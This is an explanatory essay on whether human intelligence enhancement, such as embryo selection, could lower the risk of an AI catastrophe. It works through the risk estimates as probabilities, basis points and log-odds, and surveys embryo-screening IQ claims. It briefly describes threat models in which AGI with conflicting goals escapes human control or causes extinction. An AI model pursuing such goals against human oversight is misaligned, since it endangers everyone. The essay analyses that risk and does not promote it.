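# Human enhancement and AI catastrophe: small reductions in risk, decisive rescue, and the overriding of rights

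## What is the argument that smarter humans could avert an AI catastrophe?

Human cognitive enhancement means raising people's mental ability by biological or technical means. Some methods would work on living adults, while others, known as reprogenetics, would affect which genes a future child receives. Most of the debate about enhancement concerns health, fairness and what parents may choose for their children. In recent years a handful of writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence have also argued for pursuing enhancement because people much smarter than anyone alive today might be able to prevent an AI catastrophe that unenhanced people probably cannot.

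In an AI catastrophe, AI causes human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. These writers expect it to come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. An AGI whose goals conflicted with human survival could be very hard to stop, and they think nobody knows how to make an AGI's goals reliably safe, a problem researchers call alignment.

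### Who makes the argument, and why

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the argument's main advocates, is a mathematician who spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. According to Mother Jones (2026), he concluded that neither he nor anyone else is smart enough to solve alignment. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to build a case for editing the genes of human embryos. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, argue for enhancement on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Chase Denecke and Ben Korpan made a similar argument in a 2023 essay. Their company, Bootstrap Bio, hoped to modify intelligence but ran out of money. One of its investors, Malcolm Collins, thinks humanity will either become much more capable or die out.

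Benson-Tilsen (2026) argues in *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* that alignment research lacks insight, and that money buys little of it. He compares the field to the ancient Greeks trying to reach the Moon within fifteen years. There may also be only one attempt. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but a failed AGI might leave nobody to learn from it, so the theory has to be right beforehand. Benson-Tilsen develops this point in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), written under his online name, tsvibt (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification). He adds that someone who merely wants a powerful AI can keep trying until one works. Greater intelligence should therefore help careful researchers more than careless ones.

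Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on self-knowledge. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the book's website, compares present-day researchers to alchemists, who often believed they were close to making gold. A researcher's belief that he has solved alignment is similarly poor evidence that he has. Their example of better thinking is Einstein, who found general relativity by thinking hard about slight evidence, long before satellite clocks could confirm it. People one or two steps beyond Einstein might catch their own rationalisations and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they won't.

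Many AI researchers would rather have AI systems do this work. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve alignment would already be smart enough to be dangerous, and that people who cannot solve the problem cannot check the answer. The objection is weaker where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as is often true in mathematics. The two camps disagree partly because they differ on how much of alignment is like this. Enhanced humans would at least begin with ordinary human emotions and motives. Even so, Yudkowsky and Soares say it is very uncertain whether the plan would work. They also say that governments would first have to shut down the race to build superhuman AI, and that a large number of enhanced researchers would then need years or decades to think.

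Benson-Tilsen also uses the reversal test, a shorter argument from a paper co-written by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Hardly anyone believes that making humanity less intelligent would lower the risk from AI. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the safest one, so a higher level would probably be safer. He says this is not a proof. The first step is open to doubt, since a less intelligent humanity would presumably take longer to build AGI. Even if the test succeeds, it shows only that enhancement would probably lower the risk, not whether it would do so by a tenth or a millionth.

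### Ways out other than alignment

Even without solving alignment, enhanced people could help by weakening the case for building AGI. The public case rests largely on promised benefits such as cures, cheap energy and general abundance. If millions of exceptionally able people were already supplying these, there would be less reason to risk building AGI. Benson-Tilsen guesses that this effect is "presumably not very large", because many of the people who build AI want money or status and would find another justification. A commenter on his essay *New cause area* (2026) says that developers pursue AGI because they think they can build it and expect it to be cheaper and more capable than any human genius, in which case a supply of clever people would hardly change their motives.

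Treaties, professional rules and social norms for regulating AI are difficult to design, and *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, also from Yudkowsky and Soares's website, suggests that smarter people would design better ones. Benson-Tilsen mainly has in mind a very long-lasting ban on AGI research. Data centres are fairly easy to find, but a ban on theoretical work that needs only an ordinary computer is much harder to enforce, and nobody has a good solution to that yet.

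Benson-Tilsen also expects enhanced people to put social pressure on those building AGI. AI researchers can now dismiss a warning by saying that the critic does not understand the technology. That would be harder if many people who were clearly more able and better informed said that AGI must not be built. Some enhanced people might also come to lead AI laboratories, see the danger sooner than today's leaders do, and stop. He grants that very intelligent people can deceive themselves too, but thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete.

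All of this is speculation about people who do not exist, and they could speed up AGI instead. But the list matters because the argument's author has moved towards it. In *New cause area* he is unsure whether enhancement would help more by solving alignment or by finding some other way to make the world safe.

### What is on sale in 2026

Parents can already buy embryo screening. A laboratory reads the DNA of embryos created through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), and software adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to score each embryo. NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) reports that two American companies, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, include predictions of intelligence, while a third, Orchid, calculates only health risks. Screening costs up to $50,000, not including IVF. A former president of the American College of Medical Genetics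 and Genomics told NPR that the evidence does not support the accuracy of such scores, especially for traits like IQ. The companies say they have validated them. The expected gain is small in any case. Mother Jones cites a 2019 estimate of about 2.5 IQ points from choosing among five embryos.

The argument needs strong enhancement, which *HIA and X-risk part 2* (Benson-Tilsen, 2026) describes as a gain of 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to take an average person to genius. No company sells enhancement that strong. Editing an embryo's genes for reproduction is illegal in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that Origin Genomics, a New York start-up, is still testing its editing technology on cells and is targeting genes that cause disease. More powerful forms of reprogenetics would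 select or edit laboratory-grown cells over several rounds before making an embryo. The main obstacle, according to *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (tsvibt, 2024), is that nobody can yet reliably give such a cell the chemical state needed for a healthy child to develop. The children would also have to grow up before they could help avert a catastrophe, and they could not have consented to being enhanced.

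Methods for adults would avoid both of those difficulties. Researchers might edit genes in living brain cells, link distant brain regions through millions of electrodes, or transplant new neurons. Benson-Tilsen sees no clear path to strong enhancement in any of these, and thinks they would also take decades without very large investment. Another option is to copy a human brain into software, but he considers this very dangerous because even partial success might be a large step towards AGI.

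### The argument as a chain

In its shortest form, in *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project* (2025), the case goes like this. Humanity is short of good ideas, ideas depend on brainpower, reprogenetics is the best way to get more brainpower, and there is a fair chance of having enough time. Written out so that one can put numbers on it, the argument has five steps:

1. An AI catastrophe will happen if nobody carries out the enhancement programme.
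2. Strong enhancement works.
3. It arrives in time.
4. Enough of the enhanced people work on safety.
5. They avert the catastrophe.

The baseline risk is the probability of an AI catastrophe without the programme. Published estimates of AI catastrophe risk run from a few per cent to near certainty, although they cover different periods and slightly different outcomes. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5% for something like human extinction (10% on one wording), according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey. Mother Jones reports that Benson-Tilsen puts the risk at around 20% by 2050. Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die if the race to superintelligence continues.

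For enhancement to save the world, all five steps have to come true, so their probabilities multiply. Take a baseline risk of 20%. Suppose, purely for illustration, that strong enhancement works with probability 50%, arrives in time with probability 25%, leads enough people into safety work with probability 40%, and that those people succeed with probability 10%. Then

0.20 × 0.50 × 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.001,

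or one chance in a thousand. None of these inputs is absurdly pessimistic. Benson-Tilsen reasons in the same way about adult methods: the lack of a clear path reduces the probability of overall success "multiplicatively", on top of the ordinary doubt about whether a project will go well.

Probabilities this small are easier to express in basis points. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, or 1 in 10,000. The product above is ten basis points, enough to lower a baseline risk of 20% to 19.9%.

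Each factor must be the probability of that step given that all the earlier ones hold. Using an unconditional probability instead can cause a large error. Suppose again that the baseline risk is 20%, that enhancement works, that enhanced people are ready in thirty years, and that three quarters of the possible catastrophes would come before then. Enhancement then arrives in time in only a quarter of the futures in which a catastrophe is coming, so it arrives in time to matter in 5% of all possible futures. Multiplying 20% by 85%, the chance of reaching year thirty without a catastrophe, would give 17%. That figure is too high because most of the 85% consists of futures in which no catastrophe is coming.

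The chance of success should be estimated with the same care, because futures in which a catastrophe threatens are disproportionately ones in which alignment is hard, and even very able people are more likely to fail in them. Dependence between steps can also raise a probability. A world that had halted AI development for decades would have more time for enhancement, and would probably also send more of its best minds into safety work. Estimating these two steps separately for an average world, then multiplying the estimates, could easily understate the probability that both happen.

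The number of enhanced people who would work on safety is perhaps the hardest factor to estimate. Benson-Tilsen assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone, partly because restricting it would be unjust and partly because he doubts that anyone could restrict it. Nobody would then choose recipients for their good intentions or assign them a career. The commenter on *New cause area* doubts that the children of rich, driven parents would devote themselves to reducing the risk. Benson-Tilsen replies that among a great many enhanced people, some should also have the wisdom and persistence that the work demands.

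### Success or failure, and two questions

Proponents usually present the final step as a yes-or-no event. Either enhanced researchers solve alignment or find another way out, and humanity survives, or they fail and everyone dies, as they would have anyway. This follows naturally from the belief that AGI allows only one attempt. It also fits the advice in Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* to "play to our outs" (in card games, an out is a card that would still win a losing hand). He warns against incremental gains that do not improve the chance of overall success.

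Benson-Tilsen sometimes describes the benefit as a change in probability. He guesses that having a way out in 40 years instead of 50 would cut the risk by roughly a percentage point. But this figure comes from the chance that AGI arrives during those ten years, and he assumes a complete rescue in either case.

Much of what enhanced people might do would help without averting a catastrophe by itself. They might make a treaty somewhat harder to evade, persuade a few laboratories to slow down, or find one of a hundred results that alignment turns out to require. An all-or-nothing framing leaves out these contributions, and any harm from enhancement, because it counts only the chance that enhancement turns catastrophe into safety. A marginal framing counts the whole difference that enhancement makes to the probability of catastrophe, upward or downward.

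The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If an accident would kill a million people, a safety measure that lowers its chance by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) saves 100 lives in expectation, although it will almost certainly make no difference to anyone. An AI catastrophe would be far worse than that accident. How much, then, does the case for human enhancement change if enhancement would lower the risk by a few basis points rather than offer a small chance of a complete rescue?

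Benson-Tilsen rejects using a supposed benefit to humanity to pressure people in their reproductive choices, but others may use his argument less carefully. Many people would accept overriding someone's right if doing so would certainly save everyone alive. It is much less clear that they should accept it to lower the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 19.95%.

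## What changes when success or failure becomes a reduction in probability?

The marginal effect of an enhancement programme is the difference between two probabilities:

marginal effect = P(catastrophe without the programme) − P(catastrophe with the programme)

The baseline risk is the probability of an AI catastrophe without enhancement. If enhancement would reduce that risk from 20% to 19.95%, its marginal effect is 0.05 percentage points, or five basis points. A negative result would mean that enhancement makes a catastrophe more likely. Both probabilities are about the same world, differing only in the decision about enhancement. Comparing societies that choose enhancement with societies that reject it would give a different number, because a society patient enough to spend decades on enhancement may also regulate AI strictly.

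The same subtraction appears in a reply to *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021), a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good with their money and careers. The commenter defined the good done by researchers who study catastrophic risks as the risk in a world without them minus the risk in ours. Nobody can observe the world without them, so the commenter could offer only a feeling of being "at least twice as worried" about AI if the whole field vanished.

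Enhancement poses the same problem. The usual way round it is to divide the future into scenarios and estimate the effect in each. Let *w* be the probability of a scenario, *a* the risk of catastrophe in that scenario without the programme, and *b* the risk with it. The overall risk without the programme is the sum of *w* × *a* over all the scenarios, and the overall risk with it is the sum of *w* × *b*. Subtracting one from the other gives

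marginal effect = sum of *w* × (*a* − *b*).

This works only if the scenarios describe things the programme does not alter, such as how hard alignment is or whether enhancement would work if somebody tried it. Otherwise the weights would differ between the two sums. A scenario in which enhancement could never have worked adds nothing to the difference between the sums, since *a* and *b* are then equal.

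NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, describes a similar way to judge charities by estimating the chance of success at each step and then how large the success would be. He warns that the results are subjective, and that even the estimator may stop trusting them after pushing the method far enough.

### A small chance of rescue and a small certain reduction

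Suppose one programme has probability *q* of eliminating a risk *r*, and otherwise does nothing. A second programme is certain to lower the same risk by *q* × *r*. For someone who maximises expected value, the two are equally good.

The proof is short. Let *L* be the difference in value between a future without a catastrophe and a future with one. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, the expected value of the future is the value of a safe future minus *p* × *L*, so *p* is the only thing that either programme can change. Under the first programme the risk is zero with probability *q* and *r* with probability 1 − *q*, which makes the overall risk

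*q* × 0 + (1 − *q*) × *r* = *r* − *qr*.

Under the second programme, the risk is *r* − *qr* by definition. If the baseline risk is 20%, a one-in-400 chance of complete rescue is worth exactly as much as a guaranteed cut to 19.95%.

The proof assumes that the first programme is equally likely to succeed whether or not a future was heading for catastrophe. If that is false, *q* must be the chance of success in the futures that were heading for catastrophe.

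A guaranteed reduction in risk is still a gamble, because humanity either suffers a catastrophe or it doesn't. If the programme never does harm, a guaranteed cut of five basis points means that it prevents a catastrophe in one future out of 2,000 and makes no difference in the other 1,999. Hilary Greaves, a philosopher who worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, made this point in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. She said that anyone who wants to be fairly sure of making a difference should not work on preventing extinction, because the chance that one person's contribution decides the outcome is minuscule.

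Some people care about making a difference themselves, and for them the equivalence can fail. Greaves, Thomas and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that this desire can conflict with benevolence. If people are also risk-averse about the difference they make, their preferences can violate stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some.

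Suppose enhancement would prevent a catastrophe in ten futures out of 10,000 and cause a catastrophe in five others. Someone who dreads making things worse might refuse to support it, although refusing leaves humanity five basis points more likely to be destroyed. Ordinary risk aversion gives no reason to refuse, because it concerns how the world turns out, not who made it turn out that way. It also gives no reason to prefer a guaranteed reduction of five basis points to the gamble, since humanity is equally likely to survive either way.

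Restating a chance of rescue as a reduction in risk therefore does not make enhancement more valuable. If the estimate of its value changes, that is because people now count things they left out under the all-or-nothing framing, or no longer count things they had wrongly included.

### What goes into the estimate

The first change is that partial contributions count. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* (2023) gives a simple model, which assumes that expanding the AI safety workforce from 350 people to 10,000 would lower the risk by ten percentage points and that each new person would contribute equally. One extra career then lowers the risk by about 0.001 percentage points. Nobody in this model rescues humanity alone, so an estimate that counted only single-handed rescues would value each of those careers at zero. It would also assign no value to the work of enhanced people who only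 made a treaty harder to evade.

An estimate of how much enhancement reduces risk should count only the catastrophes it prevents, and leave out successes in futures that would have been safe anyway. Imagine 1,000 futures with enhanced researchers, 200 of which would end in catastrophe without them. Suppose the researchers solve alignment in 100 of the 1,000. If those successes were spread evenly, we could multiply the 10% chance of success by the 20% risk and conclude that enhancement prevents 20 catastrophes. But enhanced researchers are more likely to succeed where alignment is easy, and there unenhanced people would have managed too. If 96 of the 100 successes come in futures that were already safe, enhancement prevents only four catastrophes.

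A commenter on the funding proposal *.01% Fund* (Linch, 2022) suggests that there may be "a fair number of worlds where we're either doomed or saved by default". In those worlds, *a* and *b* are both close to 100% or both close to zero, so such scenarios add almost nothing to the sum, however able the enhanced people are.

The same discount applies to individual careers. An enhanced researcher might take a post that another good researcher would have filled, or publish a result that someone else would have found two years later. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* includes a factor for this replaceability when estimating what an additional early-career researcher achieves. Replaceability probably matters less for people who can do things that nobody else can, and proponents of strong enhancement hope to produce such people. It would matter a great deal if enhancement only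 produced more people with abilities that others already have.

It is also easy to count the same benefit twice. Suppose a treaty would lower the risk by two percentage points, but needs both enhanced negotiators and monitoring satellites that someone else has to build. The treaty fails if either is missing, so each seems responsible for the full two points, and together they seem responsible for four. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the credit by averaging what each contributor adds over every order in which they could have joined. Here it gives them one point each. NunoSempere recommends approximating it by scaling down an estimate according to how many people or steps the result depends on.

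That makes sense when adding up the achievements of many projects, but the marginal effect is still the right measure for a decision about a single programme. If the satellites are coming anyway, the negotiators would lower the risk by two points. If there is only an even chance of satellites, they would lower it by one point in expectation.

Finally, any harm, such as speeding up AGI, goes in with a minus sign.

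### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. The baseline risk is 20%. Strong enhancement has a 50% chance of working, a 15% chance of being ready before AGI, and a 40% chance of leading enough people into safety work. Multiplying the last three numbers gives a 3% chance that enough enhanced people are working on safety in time.

An all-or-nothing estimate needs one more number, the chance that they remove the risk completely. At 10%, the result is

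0.03 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.0006,

or six basis points. A marginal estimate also asks what happens in the other 90% of cases. Suppose there is a 50% chance that enhanced people cut the risk by two percentage points, a 20% chance that they raise it by one point, and a 20% chance that they leave it unchanged.

| What enhanced people do | Probability | Risk afterwards | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
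| Remove the risk | 10% | 0% | 6.0 basis points |
| Lower it slightly | 50% | 18% | 3.0 basis points |
| Leave it unchanged | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Raise it slightly | 20% | 21% | −0.6 basis points |
| All cases | 100% | 17.2% on average | 8.4 basis points |

The programme as a whole lowers the risk from 20% to 19.916%. Including partial contributions raises the estimated reduction by two fifths, which is useful but doesn't change the case much. Most of the benefit still comes from the small chance of a complete rescue, though that could easily change. If enhanced people's successes fell mostly in futures that were already safe, as in the example of 1,000 futures, the first row would shrink from 6 basis points to 1.2 and the total to 3.6. Partial contributions would then provide most of the benefit.

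The earlier factors multiply everything in the table. Even if enhanced people were certain to remove the whole risk, the total would be 0.03 × 0.20, or 60 basis points. A larger estimate would require a higher baseline risk, or a higher probability that enhancement works, arrives in time or attracts people to safety work.

Enhancement can raise the risk even when one of the steps needed to reduce it fails. In this example there is a 4.5% chance that enhancement works and arrives in time but too few enhanced people go into safety (0.50 × 0.15 × 0.60). The table counts no change in risk in those futures. But very able people who don't work on safety will work on something else, and some of them may build AI. If they raised the risk by one percentage point, that would subtract 4.5 basis points from the total expected reduction, leaving 3.9. They might instead lower the risk, say by making the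 promised benefits of AGI less tempting. An estimator who sets the effect to zero because a step failed may be leaving out one of the largest terms.

### The baseline in futures where AGI comes late

Another weakness of the table is its 20% baseline for futures in which enhanced people are ready before AGI. That figure is the average risk over all futures, including the many in which AGI comes too early for enhanced people to help. The risk could be quite different when AGI comes later.

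The risk might be lower. In some of those futures AGI never arrives. In others it arrives late because governments were cautious, or ordinary researchers have had decades longer to work on alignment. The risk might also be higher, because computing power could become so cheap that hundreds of groups can build AGI, or a long ban could collapse and set off a hurried race.

Because the late futures make up only 15% of the total, their risk can vary a lot without changing the average much. The overall risk is 20% if the risk is 10% in the late futures and about 21.8% in the rest, and also if it is 40% in the late futures and about 16.5% in the rest. In the first case, a complete rescue is worth three basis points instead of six, and the total falls from 8.4 to 5.4. In the second, it is worth twelve, and the total rises to 14.4. Two people who agree on every number in the original example could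 therefore still reach totals that differ by a factor of nearly three.

The other correct method is to keep the 20% and use, as the timing factor, the probability that enhancement arrives in time given that a catastrophe is coming. If the risk in late futures is 10%, that factor is 0.15 × 0.10 ÷ 0.20, or 7.5%, and a complete rescue again comes to three basis points. It is a mistake to combine the 20% from one method with the 15% from the other. For partial contributions, working with the risk in late futures is usually simpler, because a cut "from 20% to 18%" describes how enhanced people would change the odds before anyone knew the outcome.

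### Basis points, proportions and log-odds

The basis point (0.01%) comes from finance, where it measures small changes in interest rates. Linch, then at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, was using it for existential risk by November 2021, when *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* asked what a reduction of one basis point was worth. Existential risk covers human extinction and the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, from AI or any other cause. A few months later, *.01% Fund* proposed paying for projects that could lower this risk by at least one basis point if all went well. Linch also mentioned projects "in the microdoom (0.0001%) region". A microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe, so a basis point is 100 microdooms, and the worked example comes to 840 microdooms.

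Linch meant the fund mainly for areas outside AI, where people understood better what would help. Linch worried that a target of one basis point might draw people away from work with an uncertain chance of solving a large part of the problem, and thought this could happen within AI but that other areas mostly didn't carry enough risk for it. The equivalence between *q* × *r* and a gamble on full rescue partly answers this worry, since a long shot at solving alignment can also be scored in basis points. But it doesn't help if people neglect long shots because they find them harder to score.

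A basis point is an absolute change of 0.01 percentage points. A commenter on the proposal asked whether "0.01%" meant this or 0.01 per cent of the existing risk, which at a baseline of 20% would be only a fifth of a basis point. The time period matters too. Two people can agree about how much a project changes the risk over the next ten years but disagree about how much it changes the total risk, if one thinks the danger from AI will last a decade and the other thinks it will last a century.

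A project's effect on total risk also depends on the other risks humanity faces. Another commenter on *.01% Fund* imagines a project that removes a 1% risk of extinction. If there are no other risks, total risk falls from 1% to 0%, a gain of 100 basis points. If other, independent risks have a 99% chance of destroying humanity, total risk falls from 99.01% to 99%, a gain of one basis point. The project removes the same danger in both cases, but in the second, something else would probably destroy humanity anyway. The chance of survival rises by about 1% of its previous value either way, from 99% to 100% or from 0.99% to 1%. The commenter therefore prefers to measure proportional changes in the chance of survival. Linch thought the argument reasonable but had chosen absolute basis points partly because they are simpler.

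The problem is small when the numbers are less extreme. If other independent dangers have a 10% chance of destroying humanity, cutting AI risk by one basis point lowers total risk by 0.9 basis points. But people seem to find this kind of reasoning hard. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked 783 American adults to divide an imaginary $100 million among projects against three independent risks. Humanity has to survive all three, so the probabilities of survival multiply. If humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one danger and a 40% chance of surviving another, raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because 9% × 40% is more than 4% × 80%. The participants spread their money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. The pattern persisted in further versions of the task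 that stressed survival.

Yudkowsky prefers a different scale, log-odds. The odds of survival are the probability of survival divided by the probability of catastrophe, so a 20% risk means odds of four to one. Log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio, and in base 2 each doubling of the odds adds one bit. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was almost certain to lose and should aim to "die with dignity", by which he meant raising the log-odds of survival. *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* describes this as replacing a binary goal with one that people can achieve by degrees. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to Yudkowsky, calls his framing demotivating but does not dispute the measure.

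The scales differ most when the risk is close to 0% or 100%. The table shows how large a reduction of one basis point is on each scale.

| Baseline risk | Share of the risk removed | Proportional gain in survival | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.015 bits |
| 20% | 0.05% | 0.013% | 0.0009 bits |
| 99.9% | 0.01% | 10% | 0.14 bits |

Reducing the risk of catastrophe by one basis point has the same expected value whatever the baseline, one ten-thousandth of the difference in value between survival and catastrophe. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's pessimism may naturally feel that it matters more when the risk is high. At a 20% risk, the reduction looks trivial on every scale. At 99.9%, it raises the chance of survival by a tenth, from 0.10% to 0.11%, and adds about 150 times as many bits of log-odds as it does at 20%. But equal gains in bits can differ in expected value.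 Raising the chance of survival from one in a million to two in a million and raising it from one in a thousand to two in a thousand each add about one bit, but the second is worth a thousand times as much.

Log-odds are more useful for thinking about how contributions combine. Suppose humanity has a 0.1% chance of survival, and ten separate efforts would each double the odds. Together they would raise the chance to about 51%. The first doubling would add ten basis points, and the last, from about 34% to 51%, would add almost 1,700. If enhancement were one of those efforts, its effect on the chance of survival would depend heavily on how many of the others succeeded. On Yudkowsky and Soares's view of the risk, enhanced researchers might add hundreds of basis points if AI development were halted, as the two propose, but only a few if it were not.

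## Do small gains in intelligence lower the risk, or only very large ones?

In the worked example, enhanced people had a 50% chance of lowering the risk slightly. Some advocates of enhancement would put that chance close to zero. If making AGI safe takes an insight that nobody alive could have, people who are only a little cleverer will probably not have it either.

### The case for very large gains

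Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, sets a target of many people whose cognitive ability is seven standard deviations above the mean. A standard deviation is 15 IQ points, so the target is 105 points above average. About one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance, and only a little over 100 billion people have ever lived. No IQ test could confirm such a score, because IQ reflects a person's rank within a population.

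He chose seven because he expects that handling AGI safely will require solving philosophical problems that the present population cannot solve in the few decades available. About one person in a billion is six standard deviations above the mean, so roughly eight such people should already be alive. He does not aim higher because larger changes to human biology would add danger for no clear benefit.

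On this view, the ability of the best thinkers is what counts. tsvibt thinks removing lead from the environment should be a priority, but does not expect it to raise humanity's maximum intelligence much. He also doubts that brain training, better sleep or drugs that sharpen concentration would raise people's best performance, though they might help people reach it more often.

Benson-Tilsen's advice to "play to our outs" leads to the same conclusion. A card player who can win only if the last card is a queen should play as if it will be, because she will lose with any other card, however she plays. He sees strong enhancement as one of humanity's few outs. He argues that a pause in AI development would be largely wasted unless somebody used the time to prepare a way out, and he would rather work on that than on easier gains that wouldn't change the outcome.

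This is good advice about gains that leave the result unchanged, but it doesn't help us identify them. A gain of seven IQ points might make no difference, or it might occasionally determine whether somebody solves alignment in time.

### Why a step becomes a slope

In 2014 the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a model for such cases in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, published by the Global Priorities Project. It covers problems that people need to solve only once, such as proving a theorem or designing an economical fusion reactor. Each problem has a difficulty *D*, and effort achieves nothing until it reaches *D*, when the problem is completely solved.

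But nobody knows *D* in advance. Suppose a problem might take 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 researcher-years, and all four seem equally likely. Increasing the effort from 90 researcher-years to 110 raises the chance of a solution from 25% to 50%, because it turns failure into success if the problem takes 100 researcher-years and makes no difference in the other three cases. Going from 110 to 130 would add nothing, but only because the example has just four possible difficulties. If *D* could also lie anywhere in between, the chance of a solution would rise gradually with every increase in effort.

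When people don't know even the order of magnitude of *D*, Cotton-Barratt suggests a log-uniform distribution as a rough approximation. *D* is then as likely to lie between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000. If *x* is the smallest plausible difficulty and *y* the largest, the probability that an effort of *z* is enough is the share of the logarithmic scale that *z* has covered:

P(solved) = ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*).

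Now raise the effort by 10%, from *z* to 1.1*z*, and subtract the old probability from the new one:

ln(1.1*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*) − ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*) = ln(1.1) / ln(*y*/*x*).

The gain does not depend on the starting effort. If the plausible difficulties span four orders of magnitude, *y*/*x* is 10,000 and the gain is 0.0953 / 9.21, or about 1 percentage point. Doubling the effort would add 7.5 points. That range is reasonable for this kind of ignorance. Cotton-Barratt's rough test is that no tenfold range of difficulty should have more than a 30% chance of containing *D*, and here each has 25%.

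So in about one future out of 100, the extra effort determines whether anybody solves the problem. It changes nothing in the rest, much as advocates of very large gains would expect.

Past failures make the slope slightly steeper, because they rule out the easiest possibilities. If researchers have already covered the first of the four orders of magnitude without success, only three remain, and 10% more total effort adds 1.4 percentage points to the chance of success.

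Raising the chance of solving alignment by one percentage point lowers the risk of catastrophe by less than one percentage point. Suppose alignment has a 50% chance of remaining unsolved, and that this would lead to catastrophe 40% of the time. The baseline risk is then 20%, as before, and 10% more effort lowers it by about 0.4 percentage points. In the previous worked example, there was only a 3% chance that enough enhanced people would be working on safety in time. Multiplying by that chance gives an expected reduction in risk of about 1.2 basis points.

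### When the slope is flat

The formula applies only when the effort lies between *x* and *y*. If alignment needs at least a hundred times as much effort as people will make before AGI, adding 10% to that effort achieves nothing, and the all-or-nothing view is correct.

How much this matters depends on how sure we can be that alignment is out of reach. A commenter on Cotton-Barratt's article asked how long he would expect to practise a levitation spell from Harry Potter before it worked. Cotton-Barratt agreed that his model assumes a problem is solvable. He said that if it is solvable only with probability *p*, the value of working on it should be multiplied by *p*. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives teleportation as another example, since the laws of physics may forbid it.

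The same discount applies if a problem is solvable in principle but too hard to solve in time. Someone who is 90% sure that alignment is out of reach, and otherwise accepts the log-uniform model, should expect 10% more effort to raise the chance of a solution by ten basis points instead of 103. At 99%, the increase is one basis point, and at 99.9% it is a tenth of a basis point. Pessimism greatly reduces the effect of small gains, but only something close to certainty removes it.

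That much certainty is hard to defend. Benson-Tilsen says that alignment involves deep mysteries about minds and values, which is a good reason to think it very difficult but also a reason to be unsure how difficult. His comparison with ancient Greeks trying to reach the Moon is a partial answer. Ten per cent more Greek engineers would not have got there, and a Greek who applied the log-uniform model to a few plausible-looking orders of magnitude would have been far too hopeful. People who know little about a problem can easily set *y* too low, but they can also set *x* too high. AI researchers disagree so widely about the danger that it would be strange to be 99.9% sure of either mistake.

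The slope can also be uneven. The Global Priorities Project article describes a task that combines an unknown part with a long, predictable part, say 1,000 researcher-years of routine work. No effort below 1,000 researcher-years can succeed, however lucky the researchers are. In another case, a slow method is sure to work after 100,000 researcher-years, so if people were going to put in 95,000, an extra 10% would be enormously valuable. Breaking a research problem into smaller questions doesn't necessarily help, because one question may contain nearly all the difficulty.

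### Predicted gains from each method

Nucleus Genomics, one of the companies selling embryo screening, announced a new model in September 2026 and advertised a gap of about 14 IQ points between embryos. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* explains that this is the expected difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. The expected gain over an average embryo is about half that, or 7.2 points by the company's figures. With five embryos the gap is 10.8 points, so the gain would be about 5.4. Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, cites an outside analysis in which the gain over an average embryo is closer to 5 points.

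Other estimates are similar or lower. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* gives 2025 figures from Herasight, a competitor, of six points with five embryos and six to nine overall. According to *Want a tall, smart child?*, researchers who assessed the technology as they would any medical screening test expect "perhaps a few IQ points".

A sceptical essay, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, shows where such numbers come from. Its author simulated 100,000 families choosing from ten embryos with the best predictor that he or she thought possible, and found a gain of six points. For comparison, when one person takes an IQ test twice within a month, the two scores differ by eight points on average. The simulation is close to a simple formula:

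gain in IQ points ≈ 15 × √(*R*²/2) × *m*.

Here *R*² is the share of the variation in intelligence that the genetic score explains. The formula halves it because the genetic variance among siblings is half that of the whole population. *m* is how far above average the best embryo's score is likely to be, in standard deviations. It is 1.54 for ten embryos, 1.87 for twenty and only 3.24 for a thousand, so each extra embryo soon adds little.

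With the essay's *R*² of 14%, the formula gives 6.1 points. With the roughly 19% that Nucleus reports, it gives 7.1, almost exactly the company's figure. The company and the critic therefore differ by about a point for ten embryos, because they disagree about how accurate the scores are. The essay treats 14% as a ceiling, and the scores available when it appeared explained only 4.9% of the variance, which gives 3.6 points. Some of the difference may come from how researchers correct for errors in the short cognitive test that many of these studies use.

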